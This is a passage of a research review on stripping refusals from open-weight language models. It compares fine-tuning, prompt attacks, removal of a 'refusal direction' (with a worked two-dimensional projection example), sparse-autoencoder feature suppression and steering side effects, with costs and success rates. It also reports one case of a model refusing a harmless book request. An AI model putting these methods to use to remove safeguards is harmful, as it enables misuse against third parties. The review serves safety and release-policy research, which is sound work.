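The models the FAR.AI group chose may have had fairly weak safety training. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, including five that other researchers had specially hardened. It tried nine methods of altering each model and searched through dozens of variations of each method. An alteration counted only if the model's score on a demanding general-knowledge test fell by no more than a tenth. An automated grader then rated replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether they complied and how specific and convincing they were.

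Every model reached a harmfulness score of at least 0.74 under the worst alteration, and ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged just over 0.8. Without the limit on damage to general abilities, one search produced a version of Qwen3-8B that the grader rated very harmful, but its general-knowledge score had fallen from 59% to 18%.

Hossain and colleagues then fine-tuned two larger models on 64 harmful examples. Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B scored 0.93, both above the 8-billion-parameter versions. Size gave no protection in these runs, but they were preliminary and covered only two models. According to the November update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), fewer than 100 examples are needed even for models designed to resist fine-tuning.

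Microsoft (2026) reported that training on one prompt, the smallest amount of data on record, can undo a model's refusals. SC Media's *Single prompt can undermine AI safety, Microsoft researchers find* reports that 15 models were affected.

Developers get similar results when they test their own releases. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI used further training to reduce the model's refusals of unsafe prompts to nearly 0%. OpenAI's paper on this work, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, reports that this can be done while keeping the model's scores on benchmarks such as a test of graduate-level science.

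The best recent cost figure comes from a study of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that was the strongest open-weight language model in April 2026. According to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, Yong and colleagues cut its refusals on standard tests from 100% to 5% with less than $500 of computing and about ten hours of an expert's time. The model kept nearly all its abilities. At more than $50 an hour, the expert's time would cost more than the computing. For models of this size, a published tool could therefore save a misuser only a few hundred dollars of computing, but it might help more if it replaced the expert, whose time is scarcer.

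### Prompt attacks on a model the user runs

Prompting costs almost nothing, and it is easier against an open-weight model than a closed one. The person running the model can make unlimited attempts without a company noticing and closing their account. They also control all the text the model receives, including its standing instructions and the opening of its reply. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that such methods, which need no training, work even on models hardened against fine-tuning.

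Lermen and colleagues found that the original Llama 2 chat models still refused 35% to 55% of harmful requests under a simple prompt attack, depending on the model's size. Their fine-tuned 7B and 70B models refused none under the same attack. Because the attack was basic, these figures show the minimum that prompting could do to models of that generation.

In a broader comparison, *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, February 2025) tested about a dozen prompt attacks on DeepSeek's open-weight R1 models and on closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most of the attacks increased harmful answers to some degree, and R1 seemed somewhat more vulnerable than the other models, but most attacks were much less effective than fine-tuning. The two strongest could also make the answers less useful, in ways the automated grader did not fully catch. One of them sometimes replaced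 the harmful request with a milder one, which the model then answered. Compliance rates under prompt attacks can therefore overstate how much useful help a misuser gets.

Fine-tuning can cause the same problem. One R1 model that Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned refused less than 2% of requests and scored above 93% for harmfulness. When they read its output, they found that it had stopped reasoning and that its answers had become much worse.

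Some current models resist well-known attacks almost completely. The cloud company Ubicloud compared four recent models, some open-weight and some closed, and found that three of them refused 96% to 99% of the prompts in a standard set of harmful requests. A collection of published prompt attacks also failed against all three. The fourth model, from DeepSeek, did worse. Ubicloud notes that these tests are public and that developers have optimised heavily against them, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would handle new attacks or requests unlike those in the tests.

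Less familiar requests get through more often. In CTC Sentinel (2026), Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism describes a test of 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, on requests related to terrorism. The testers sent each prompt once, used no established prompt attack and did not try again after a refusal. The models complied 17% of the time when the prompt stated a harmful purpose, and 42% of the time when it gave research as the purpose for the same request. Other people had already removed refusals from two of the 27 models, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests, so the rates for ordinary models are probably a few points lower.

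Compliance in this test also depended heavily on the subject. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but answered roughly two-thirds of those about operational security and planning. On the less protected subjects there is often no refusal to remove, as with GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks. The same is true of at least one other very capable recent model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government institutes, found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop software exploits, according to CTC Sentinel.

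### Choosing between them

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so its effect lasts. The user does the work once, saves the altered model and can then ask it anything in plain language or share it. A prompt attack has to accompany every request, and it may work on one subject and fail on the next. Retrying makes up for some of this. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, four attempts would get an answer to 94% of requests. In practice the attempts are not independent, because a request that a model firmly refuses once is likely to fail again. The user also still has to judge whether the answer is any good.

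The disadvantages of fine-tuning are that it requires powerful hardware and technical skill. Lermen and colleagues needed only one GPU for a 70-billion-parameter model, but it had to have far more memory than an ordinary home computer. Dombrowski and colleagues had eight of the most powerful GPUs then in common use, and still had to compress the 405-billion-parameter Llama model before training it. Anyone with a few hundred dollars can rent the hardware, but they also need to know how to set up the training and recognise when it has damaged the model.

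Someone using a steering vector or dictionary doesn't have to train the model but still has to pay to run it, and running the largest models already costs more than a home user can afford.

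## What did the discovery of a refusal direction add?

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) described a way to remove refusals without further training or special prompts. They initially made limited progress tracing the individual parts of the network that produce a refusal, but a simpler approach worked better. In each of the 13 open-weight chat models they studied, the largest with 72 billion parameters, they found a single direction in activation space that controls whether the model refuses.

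When researchers removed the direction from a model's activations, the model largely stopped refusing a set of 100 harmful requests, on subjects from fraud to malware. When they added it, the model refused harmless requests too. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the forum post that previewed the paper, gives the example of Google's Gemma 7B, which declined to list five books about machine learning on the grounds that doing so would be unethical. The second test is important because a badly damaged model might also stop refusing, but damage wouldn't explain why adding the same direction makes a model refuse ordinary requests in fluent English.

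The researchers counted refusals by looking for typical refusal phrases, and had another model judge whether each answer was harmful. Neither method checks whether an answer is correct, so they also gave the altered models standard tests of ability. Scores for knowledge, reasoning and mathematics barely changed, but scores fell consistently on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Some of its questions are about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models often refuse to discuss. Other altered models have lost more ability. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) found that one altered version of Gemma 3 12B scored on average 12.3% lower than the original on general tasks, and 27.8% lower on a difficult science test.

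Arditi and colleagues don't claim to know what the direction represents. They call it the refusal direction for convenience, and say it might represent "harm", "danger", or something people have no word for. There may also be more than one refusal direction. *Does a single direction mediate refusal?*, a blog post about a small reproduction of the result, cites 2026 work by Joad and colleagues that found several distinct ones. Steering along any of them had a similar effect on whether the model refused, and the choice of direction mainly affected how it refused. One direction can therefore be enough to switch refusals off even if the model doesn't store refusal in a single direction.

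### The geometry in two dimensions

Suppose a model's activations had only two entries. The model refuses requests A and B, which produce the activations (6, 0) and (8, 2), and it accepts C and D, which produce (3, −2) and (5, −4). The average is (7, 1) for the refused requests and (4, −3) for the accepted ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by that length gives the refusal direction, $\mathbf{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$.

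To find out how far an activation lies along this direction, we multiply the matching entries and add the results. For request B this gives 0.6 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 6.4. Removing the direction means subtracting exactly that amount of it:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{r})\,\mathbf{r}$$

B's activation becomes (8, 2) − 6.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.16, −3.12), which is very close to the average accepted request. The table shows the same calculation for all four requests. Its last column shows the result of steering instead, by subtracting the fixed vector (3, 4) from every activation.

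| Request | Activation | Reading along $\mathbf{r}$ | Activation after removal | Reading after subtracting (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (refused) | (6, 0) | 3.6 | (3.84, −2.88) | −1.4 |
| B (refused) | (8, 2) | 6.4 | (4.16, −3.12) | 1.4 |
| C (accepted) | (3, −2) | 0.2 | (2.88, −2.16) | −4.8 |
| D (accepted) | (5, −4) | −0.2 | (5.12, −3.84) | −5.2 |

After removal, every request has a reading of zero. A and B are now among the accepted requests, while C and D have hardly moved. Subtracting a fixed vector is less precise. It leaves B with a positive reading and moves C and D to about −5, far from where the model's activations normally are.

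Arditi and colleagues saw the same pattern in real activations, which have thousands of entries. Most harmless requests had a reading close to zero, so removal changed their activations little. In the discussion under the post, the researchers gave this as one reason why removal worked much better than subtraction. With subtraction, they couldn't get a model to consistently stop refusing and still write coherent text.

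A user can make this change while the model runs or build it permanently into the weights. Changing the weights produces an ordinary model file that the user can keep or share, as fine-tuning does.

### What it saves a misuser

One of the researchers wrote in the discussion that the method works on a 70-billion-parameter model in minutes, so a ready-made vector saves very little time for anyone who has the weights. A laboratory would therefore achieve very little by keeping its refusal vectors secret.

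Publishing the finding may matter more, because someone seeking to misuse a model might otherwise never think to compare the two averages. The finding hasn't become obsolete, since *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared several recent models with their predecessors and found no uniform rise in resistance to abliteration.

The finding made removing safeguards cheaper. Arditi and colleagues estimated that altering a 70-billion-parameter model cost less than $5 in computing, compared with just under $200 for Lermen and colleagues' fine-tuning the year before. But by 2024 the *Badllama 3* group's fine-tuning also cost only a few dollars in rented computing, so the difference in cost would matter little to someone planning serious harm.

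The savings in memory probably mattered more than the savings in money. Training a model takes much more memory than running it, because the computer also has to work out how each weight should change. Someone whose computer can barely run a model can't fine-tune it there, but may be able to remove its refusal direction.

The discovery therefore added almost nothing for people who could already fine-tune a model, and more for hobbyists who could run one but not train it. Interpretability research made the discovery possible, but sparse autoencoders did not contribute to it.

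Other researchers were also close to the same result. The post acknowledges that in 2023 Zou and colleagues had used a direction to make a model refuse more often, and that Rimsky and colleagues had tried to steer a model away from refusing but failed on open-ended answers. Andy Zou replied in the discussion that a demonstration accompanying his group's paper had already bypassed a model's refusal. Arditi's group answered that the demonstration covered one prompt on one model. The dispute was about credit, but it also suggests that withholding the 2024 paper would have delayed the method rather than prevented it.

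### The decision to publish

In the post, Arditi and colleagues concluded that publishing introduced no new risk, because people already knew that cheap fine-tuning could undo safety training and the base versions of all the models they studied were already public. They were slightly more cautious in the paper, where they accepted that the method makes it a little easier to strip safeguards from open models, but not by enough to substantially change the risk of releasing them. They also hoped that the result would inform decisions about releasing more powerful models and encourage developers to find sturdier safeguards.

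The fine-tuning argument is the better of the two, because a base model hasn't learned to follow instructions and is less useful to most people than a chat model without refusals.

Readers of the post argued about whether the method improved on fine-tuning. One doubted that anyone who compared it with a carefully optimized fine-tuning run would choose it. Others replied that fine-tuning can be expensive and unpleasant, and asked for evidence that it worked better. A defender of the work thought that a cheaper way to remove safeguards was a real result, "albeit the opposite of useful", but wanted more benchmarking before saying confidently that the method was cheaper. The same person saw no qualitative improvement over fine-tuning, and expected the method to be most useful to people short of memory or computing power. The paper's appendix compares the method with fine-tuning, but only on Llama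 3 8B, which is too little to settle the question.

A later commenter reported that the method had become very popular for stripping safeguards from open models. The commenter didn't know why people preferred it to fine-tuning, but inferred from this preference that it must be better on some measure. That is reasonable, but hobbyists may care mostly about convenience, so the method's popularity is weak evidence of the quality of the stripped models' answers.

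One of the paper's supervisors revisited the question in an undated comment under *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. When it was published, the supervisor had assumed that anyone who really wanted a model without refusals would fine-tune one, and that one such person could supply everybody else. "I was wrong on that one", the supervisor wrote, explaining that there had been real demand, probably because the method was easier and cheaper than fine-tuning and other people had written good software and tutorials for it. The supervisor still believed that stripped models would have been available without the paper, and that the paper's influence on research, including work at Meta on protecting models against the method, mattered more than its influence on misuse.

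The admission about demand is more informative than the reassurance that follows it, since anyone who helped publish a paper would like to think it did no harm. But both could be true, because the finding could have greatly increased the number of people making stripped models without much changing the number who could get one. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the paper. If software and tutorials helped, as the supervisor guesses, it is also hard to say how much of the demand came from the finding itself and how much from the tools that other people built on it.

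### Side effects on tasks that involve no refusal

If removal changed only refusals, a stripped model and the original would behave alike on any task that neither refuses. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested this with a Gemma 4 model, a Qwen3 model and a stripped version of each. Each model played the research director of a simulated fund and predicted whether a share would rise or fall, using the same prompt and analysts' reports. The test covered 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks, with five attempts at each decision, for 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 in total.

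The original models never refused, but the stripped models still made different decisions. The stripped Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the stripped Qwen 7.4 points more often. Both versions of each model saw the same evidence, and the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell, so a rising market alone doesn't explain it. When the models had to write a sentence against their own decision, the stripped versions used fewer words expressing uncertainty.

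The models' stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by a tiny 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen. Qwen also chose longer horizons much more often, with the share of its decisions that used a one-week horizon falling from 95% to about 55%. Neither model became a better investor. The stripped Gemma did better than the original in rising weeks and worse in falling ones, as expected of a model that bets on rises more often.

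One possible explanation is that the refusal direction partly represents danger, in which case a model without it might well be more optimistic. In the toy example, requests C and D had readings of 0.2 and −0.2, and removal set both to zero. That difference is too small to affect refusal, but a model might use it for something else, such as judging how alarming a piece of news is. Fafuła suggests checking how the refusal direction lines up with a direction for optimism or caution in each model, but has not done so.

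The study was limited to one task, in Polish, over a period when the market mostly rose. The same hobbyist made both stripped models and hasn't fully published the procedure, so other changes to the models may partly explain the results. Fafuła had predicted the shift towards optimism in advance, but a second prediction, about very low confidence, failed. Such comparisons also go wrong easily. The main finding of a pilot study disappeared when Fafuła replaced models that had been compressed in different ways, and a formatting fault in the stripped Gemma's files forced a complete rerun of that model.

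A slight bias toward optimism probably matters little to a misuser who wants an answer to a single question. It could matter more to someone who uses the model as an agent, because it can affect many decisions in a row. Fine-tuning also has side effects, and Fafuła didn't test a fine-tuned model, so the results don't show which method harms a model's judgement more.

### Compliance without competence

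In *Ablating Safety*, Isaac and Gervais (2026) measured compliance and skill separately on computer security work, where models sometimes refuse legitimate requests that resemble misuse. They gave three small Qwen2.5 models 30 defensive tasks, such as repairing insecure code, and 10 requests for help with misuse. They scored the defensive tasks from 0 to 1 and recorded how often the models answered the misuse requests with text that read like instructions. The figures below are averages over the three models.

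| Version of the model | Security tasks refused | Security task score | Unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17% | 0.46 | 10% |
| Original, told that the work is authorised | 11% | 0.47 | 7% |
| Random direction removed | 11% | 0.47 | 10% |
| Refusal direction removed | 11% | 0.50 | 47% |
| Fine-tuned on security tasks | 0% | 0.87 | 13% |

Removing the refusal direction raised the task score by 0.04 and unsafe compliance from 3 of 30 answers to 14. Removing the random direction, as a control, reduced refusals of legitimate tasks just as much but did not change unsafe compliance, so the rise came from removing the refusal direction and not from disturbing the model in general.

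The score had little room to rise because the original models refused only 17% of the security tasks. If a refusal scores zero, the tasks they attempted must have averaged about 0.55. Removing every refusal would therefore have raised the overall score only to about 0.55, assuming the models did equally well on the tasks they had refused. The rest of the shortfall came from lack of skill. Even the gain of 0.04 is doubtful, because the same change lowered all three models' security scores in a pilot with fewer prompts.

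Fine-tuning did much better on the tasks, and fine-tuned models complied with unsafe requests hardly more often than the original. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the training used 240 examples of the same kinds of task and could teach the models what a good answer looks like. The scoring used fixed rules, so a model may have gained points for putting its answer in the expected form as well as for being right. On four repair tasks that Isaac and Gervais could check by running the code, the original model and the one without its refusal direction each passed one, and the fine-tuned model passed two.

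The details of the removal also mattered. When the researchers removed four related directions instead of one, the task score was about the same, at 0.51, but unsafe compliance stayed at 10%. With only ten misuse requests per model, a few answers can shift these percentages considerably. The researchers also didn't measure whether the unsafe answers would have worked.

The largest of these models has 3 billion parameters, and small models have little dangerous skill, so removing their refusals adds little. In a larger model that already knows how to do a harmful task, refusal may be the main obstacle, and removing it would then add much more than it did here. This fits the wider safety gap that Dombrowski and colleagues found in larger models. If a model can't yet do the task, a misuser would need to train it or find a better model, and anyone who can do the training can remove the refusals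 at the same time.

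## Do public sparse autoencoders remove refusals better than a refusal direction?

Anyone with a model's weights can compute its refusal direction in minutes. A public sparse autoencoder therefore makes misuse easier only if its features weaken refusals more than that direction does, damage the model less, or take less work to use.

### Features as an approximation of the direction

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used the public dictionaries from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope to look for the features that cause refusals in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. To check their findings, they suppressed those features and counted how often the model then gave a harmful answer.

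They treat removing the refusal direction as the upper bound on what features can achieve, and describe feature-based methods as attempts to approximate it. They also needed the direction to find the features. They computed it first, kept only the features close to it, and then estimated which of those contributed most to a refusal. Without that filtering, the search often returned irrelevant features, such as ones for creativity or programming syntax. The only method they tried that didn't use the direction damaged the Gemma model so badly that its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 62% to 23%.

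Someone stripping a model this way already has the refusal direction after the first step and could stop there. The later steps mainly help explain how refusal works. For example, Yeo and colleagues found that the models represent harmful content and refusal with separate sets of features, and that suppressing the harm features cut the activity of the refusal features by about half. This helps researchers study why refusals fail, but someone trying to remove them doesn't need to know it.

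Features could still be worth using if they did less damage to the models' other abilities. The table shows the models' scores on mathematics problems and multiple-choice science questions after each change.

| Test | Model | Original | Refusal direction removed | Refusal features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Gemma 2 2B | 62.2% | 59.8% | 60.1% |
| Mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B | 83.7% | 84.4% | 84.2% |
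| Science | Gemma 2 2B | 73.7% | 69.4% | 72.9% |
| Science | Llama 3.1 8B | 81.7% | 81.1% | 77.6% |

Using features hurt Gemma's science score less than using the refusal direction did, but hurt Llama's more. The two methods hardly differed in their effect on mathematics scores. The features also had an advantage because Yeo and colleagues selected a new set for every test request, which is more work than a practical user would want to do.

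In the same study, a base model's dictionary captured most, though not all, of the chat model's refusal direction, which eases doubts about using such a dictionary on the chat version. The Gemma Scope dictionary, made from the base model, reproduced the direction with a cosine similarity of 0.86, where 1 means two directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles. Further training on chat data raised this to 0.98.

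In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) did a similar reconstruction for eleven kinds of refusal, from refusing to help with crime to refusing questions too vague to answer. For most kinds, the direction they rebuilt from refusal features in public dictionaries had a similarity of 0.85 to 0.97 with the ordinary direction. Steering with the average of a few features had much the same effect as steering with the ordinary direction. Both made the models refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones. The researchers could do this only for their Gemma and Llama models. They found no public dictionary for the exact Qwen chat model they used, though they easily computed its refusal directions.

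### Why a close approximation can work less well

The two-dimensional example from the discussion of the refusal direction shows what can go wrong. Request B produced the activation (8, 2), which gave a reading of 6.4 along the refusal direction (0.6, 0.8). Suppose a dictionary's refusal feature has the direction (0.8, 0.6), whose similarity to the refusal direction is 0.96, and is active on request B with a strength of 5. Suppressing the feature subtracts 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4, 3) from the activation and leaves (4, −1).

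The reading along the refusal direction is now 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.6, so a quarter of the original signal remains. The activation has also moved by 1.4 at right angles to the refusal direction, which might disturb something unrelated. Removing the refusal direction itself would have left a reading of zero and caused no sideways movement.

A user can suppress more features to remove the remaining refusals. But each additional feature tends to be less related to refusal and more related to other behavior, so the damage grows faster than the benefit.

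### The most direct comparison

*When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested whether features change refusals more efficiently than a direction. The study used public dictionaries for three sizes of Gemma 2 and for Llama 3.1 8B. An answer counted as a success only if an automated judge rated it unsafe and a separate check found it coherent. A second judge then assessed whether the answer did what the harmful request asked.

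To be fair to both methods, they compared versions that changed the model's activations by the same total amount. On Gemma 2 9B the features seemed to win, with a success rate 7 to 10 percentage points higher than the direction's. However, the researchers had suppressed the features at one layer and applied the direction at every layer, so the direction's share of the change at any one layer was small. When they applied both at the same layer, the result reversed:

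| Size of the change | Features suppressed | Direction, same layer | Direction, restricted to what the features can express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 13.5% | 17.0% | 14.2% |
| Medium | 16.3% | 22.1% | 20.0% |
| Large | 20.9% | 49.6% | 41.4% |

The second judge gave lower figures for the large change but ranked the methods in the same order. At that size, changing the features also damaged the model more than using the refusal direction did, and the model's mathematics score was 12 points lower.

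The last column helps explain the result. It shows what happened when Luo and colleagues kept only the part of the refusal direction that they could build from the suppressed features' own directions, which was 68% to 84% of it. At the medium and large sizes, this part still worked clearly better than suppressing the features. The dictionary therefore contained most of the information needed, but suppressing features was a poor way to use it.

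The features did much better than the direction on the other two large models. On Llama 3.1 8B, their success rate was 30 to 38 points higher. On Gemma 2 27B, they reached 75% with almost all answers coherent, while the direction reached 43% at best and soon made the model produce gibberish. But on these two models the researchers tested the direction only by applying it at every layer, the same comparison that had misled them on the 9B model. The Llama result is particularly hard to trust because the direction never got above 5.7% at any strength they tried. Yeo and colleagues worked with the same Llama model and found that removing the direction was effective enough to call it an upper bound.

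Another reason to think the test understates the direction's effectiveness is that Luo and colleagues pushed activations along it by a chosen amount on all four models. Arditi and colleagues had found it much more effective to remove exactly the amount present. The direction beat the features on the 9B model even with the weaker method, which makes that result more convincing, but the features' better results on Llama and the 27B model are less convincing. Someone should rerun those two tests with the stronger method, since a real advantage for the features on larger models would be the best evidence yet that sparse autoencoders add risk.

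On the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, the first judge rated 48% of the answers unsafe after the largest change, but the second found that fewer than 1% did what the request had asked. A study that relies on one automated judge can therefore easily overstate what a dictionary does. The model also scored 44 to 50 points lower in mathematics than with the refusal direction. Yeo and colleagues got much better results from the same model with a smaller and more carefully chosen set of features, so these poor results probably come from a crude choice of features and not from the dictionary itself.

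One result, from *CRaFT* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2026), favours dictionaries more clearly. On a model with 1 billion parameters, a public circuit-level dictionary, which tracks how features at different layers affect each other, had an average success rate of 57.4%, against 33.9% for the refusal direction. However, a model that small has little dangerous knowledge to unlock. The group also tested two other models, which were no larger, but did not compare the dictionary with the refusal direction on them. The refusal direction was probably too easy to beat in the comparison they did make, because removing it lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by 41 points. Arditi and colleagues saw hardly any change on such tests in larger models.

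None of these experiments compared features with fine-tuning, which a serious misuser would consider first. The best success rate with features on Llama 3.1 8B was 39%. Dombrowski and colleagues' fine-tuned 8B Llama model answered 73% of harmful biology requests, and Hossain and colleagues got high scores from fine-tuning even when they limited the damage to general ability. The tests and judges differ too much for an exact comparison, but fine-tuning scored much higher.

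### Strengthening refusal with features

Many experiments on refusal features try to make models safer, and their results are easy to misread as evidence about misuse. The best-known early example is *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained their own dictionary for Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, and found a feature that made the model refuse more often when they amplified it. The table compares amplifying this feature with adding an instruction to consider safety.

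| Version of Phi-3 Mini | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | General knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Safety instruction added | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature amplified moderately | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature amplified strongly | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

The general-knowledge test offers four options per question, so the model's score under strong amplification was not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The model got more questions wrong but did not refuse any, O'Brien and colleagues found. When they amplified a feature for Western philosophy instead, the damage was sometimes even greater. In one answer, the model credited the computer scientist Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from amplifying features in general,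 not just those related to refusal.

He, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) saw a similar trade-off in newer models. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, they trained sparse autoencoders on chat versions of Qwen3 and amplified a refusal feature in each of two models. On one set of requests, the 4B model's refusals of harmful requests rose from 68.5% to 95.0%, but its refusals of harmless ones also rose, from 3.2% to 51.6%. The researchers did not test suppressing these features.

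A misuser wants to turn refusal features down, which probably harms the model less than turning them up. Amplifying a feature activates it everywhere, even in the middle of a mathematics problem. Yeo and colleagues observed that refusal features are barely active on harmless requests, so there is little to suppress on ordinary tasks. This fits the small losses they measured, of at most about four points. The much larger losses that O'Brien and colleagues found are a serious problem for anyone who wants to use features as a safeguard, but they don't show that stripping refusals with features would ruin a model.

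### Finding and tuning the right features

Luo and colleagues' results suggest that searching a dictionary's labels for "refusal" and turning that feature down would achieve very little, although this is the easiest way to use a dictionary and a novice could do it on a website. When they suppressed the strongest refusal features in the Gemma 2 9B dictionary one at a time, the success rate never rose above 4%. They had to suppress hundreds of features together to have a substantial effect. Suppressing a large random set of features hardly weakened refusals but cut the model's mathematics score from 70% to 38%. Both Yeo and colleagues and O'Brien and colleagues also warn against relying on labels to choose features.

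In *From Concept-Aligned Tokens to Vulnerable Features*, Das, Chadha and colleagues (2026) looked for features active on the most harmful words in each of 265 harmful prompts and amplified them, using Neuronpedia's steering service and the Gemma Scope dictionaries. Across more than 10,000 attempts on Gemma 2 2B, 17.4% of the steered answers were more harmful than the unsteered ones. When they amplified the same features on harmless rewrites of the prompts, the figure was 6.0%. They conclude that the features are largely specific to the prompts they were found on.

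If that is right, someone misusing the model would have to repeat the search for each new request, whereas a refusal direction works on most requests once computed. But the test is limited evidence for this, because a harmless question leaves less room for a harmful answer, so the figure would probably have fallen even if the features transferred perfectly. A better test would use the features from one harmful prompt on a different harmful prompt.

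The 2B model also appears to have been the base version, which Google had not trained to refuse. If so, the main experiment shows that features can make answers more harmful, but provides little evidence about stripping safeguards. Das and colleagues also steered the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with only a slight effect.

Even with the right feature, a user has to work out how strongly to apply it, a step that removing a refusal direction doesn't require. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) measured the smallest push that would raise a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. In one Gemma 2 2B dictionary, the push needed varied fivefold between features, and 12 of the 100 features tested never produced that increase. At a late layer of the 9B model, 46 of 100 failed. A dictionary's geometry helped predict which features would respond easily, but not how strong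 the push had to be, so trial and error was still necessary. The study only tested strengthening refusals, and weakening them may be easier or harder.

These difficulties matter most for unskilled users, who would otherwise benefit most from a ready-made dictionary. Skilled users could overcome them, but would also know how to compute a refusal direction or fine-tune the model. Software that chose and tuned the features automatically could spare unskilled users these difficulties, but its developer would have little reason to use a dictionary when a refusal direction is simpler and works at least as well on most models.

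### Goodfire's decision to release

Publishers have said little publicly about why they consider dictionaries safe to release. The fullest explanation comes from Goodfire, which makes interpretability tools and has trained dictionaries for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. In December 2024 it opened the 70B model and its features to the public through a hosted service, and it later offered the dictionary as a download.

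Before releasing its dictionaries, Goodfire removed about 30% of the features from the 8B one and 3.5% from the 70B one, according to *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024). Those figures include dead features, which never become active, so we can't tell from them how many harmful features there were. Most of the harmful ones concerned graphic descriptions of crimes, which came from the public chat logs used to train the dictionaries. Safety researchers can ask for access to the full set.

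Goodfire's hosted service has more protection than its downloadable dictionary. *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire* (McGrath) describes filters on the service's user inputs and model outputs. Someone who runs the dictionary on their own computer has no such filters. The only protection mentioned on Goodfire's page for the download is the removal of "toxic features".

Goodfire describes removing features for dangerous or explicit content and malicious behaviour, but its descriptions don't mention features for refusing, which a misuser would want to suppress. Removing those too would have achieved little, since a misuser can find the refusal direction without a sparse autoencoder. The removals make most sense for the hosted service, where visitors cannot alter the model in other ways and might come across unpleasant content by accident.

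McGrath and colleagues didn't believe that publishing dictionaries for the leading open models of the time would meaningfully affect risks such as biological weapons or persuasion, because "the base model does not seem sufficiently capable for that". By "base model" they mean the model that the dictionary describes, not the version before chat training. They promised to track these risks and to develop safety evaluations that would become the foundation of a safety framework called a Responsible Scaling Plan.

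This reasoning depends on what the model can do, not on how well the tool removes refusals. By Goodfire's argument, publishing a program that stripped every refusal from Llama 3.3 70B with a single click would be just as acceptable, since the program would add no knowledge of biology to the model. The argument would not apply to a dictionary for a model that could give real help with a biological weapon, even if the dictionary were useless for removing refusals.

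The argument was still reasonable for Llama 3.3 70B in 2024, but it has to be made again for each new model, and it gets weaker as open models improve. It also doesn't cover lesser harms, such as fraud, for which a model of that size was already capable enough.

### What other authors say about misuse

O'Brien and colleagues accept that people could use feature steering to amplify harmful behaviour, but point out that this requires the model's weights, and that anyone with the weights can already remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. This argument is about the tool's marginal risk, so it would still apply to a much more capable model as long as fine-tuning remained easy. They assert it in two sentences and do not test it, although later results from other groups mostly support it.

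Yeo and colleagues also argue that their work reveals little that is new, but they use a different baseline. They acknowledge that their findings show how someone could undo refusals, but point out that Arditi and colleagues had already documented a similar weakness. This is a fair defence of their paper, since the refusal direction performed as well or better in most comparisons. But the earlier result also came from interpretability research, so the argument can't show that the field as a whole has added no risk.

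Joad and colleagues don't compare their work with other methods. In their ethics statement, they accept that people could misuse such techniques to suppress refusals, and say they reduced this risk by concentrating on analysis, using existing public test sets and stressing how brittle the techniques are. These precautions limit the harmful text the paper adds, but not what a reader could do with the method or the public code. The limitations section of the Alibaba group's paper covers the cost of training and the narrow range of tests, but doesn't mention misuse.

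## Do steering vectors made for harmless purposes weaken safeguards?

Most people steer a model for reasons unrelated to its refusals, such as making it answer in Portuguese, keep to a format or flatter its users less. But every steering vector changes the model's activations, and refusals depend on those activations, so a vector for Portuguese could also make the model answer a harmful request that it would normally refuse. This is little help to someone determined to remove a model's safeguards, because they can target refusal directly. It is a bigger problem for companies that build steering into a product or let customers steer a model.

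### Random directions compared with dictionary features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, measured how often this happens. They used 100 harmful requests across ten categories, and the unsteered models refused every request. The main tests covered three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families. An automated judge classified the answers and counted incoherent ones as safe. Human reviewers checked 100 answers that the judge had called harmful and agreed with the judge on 94.

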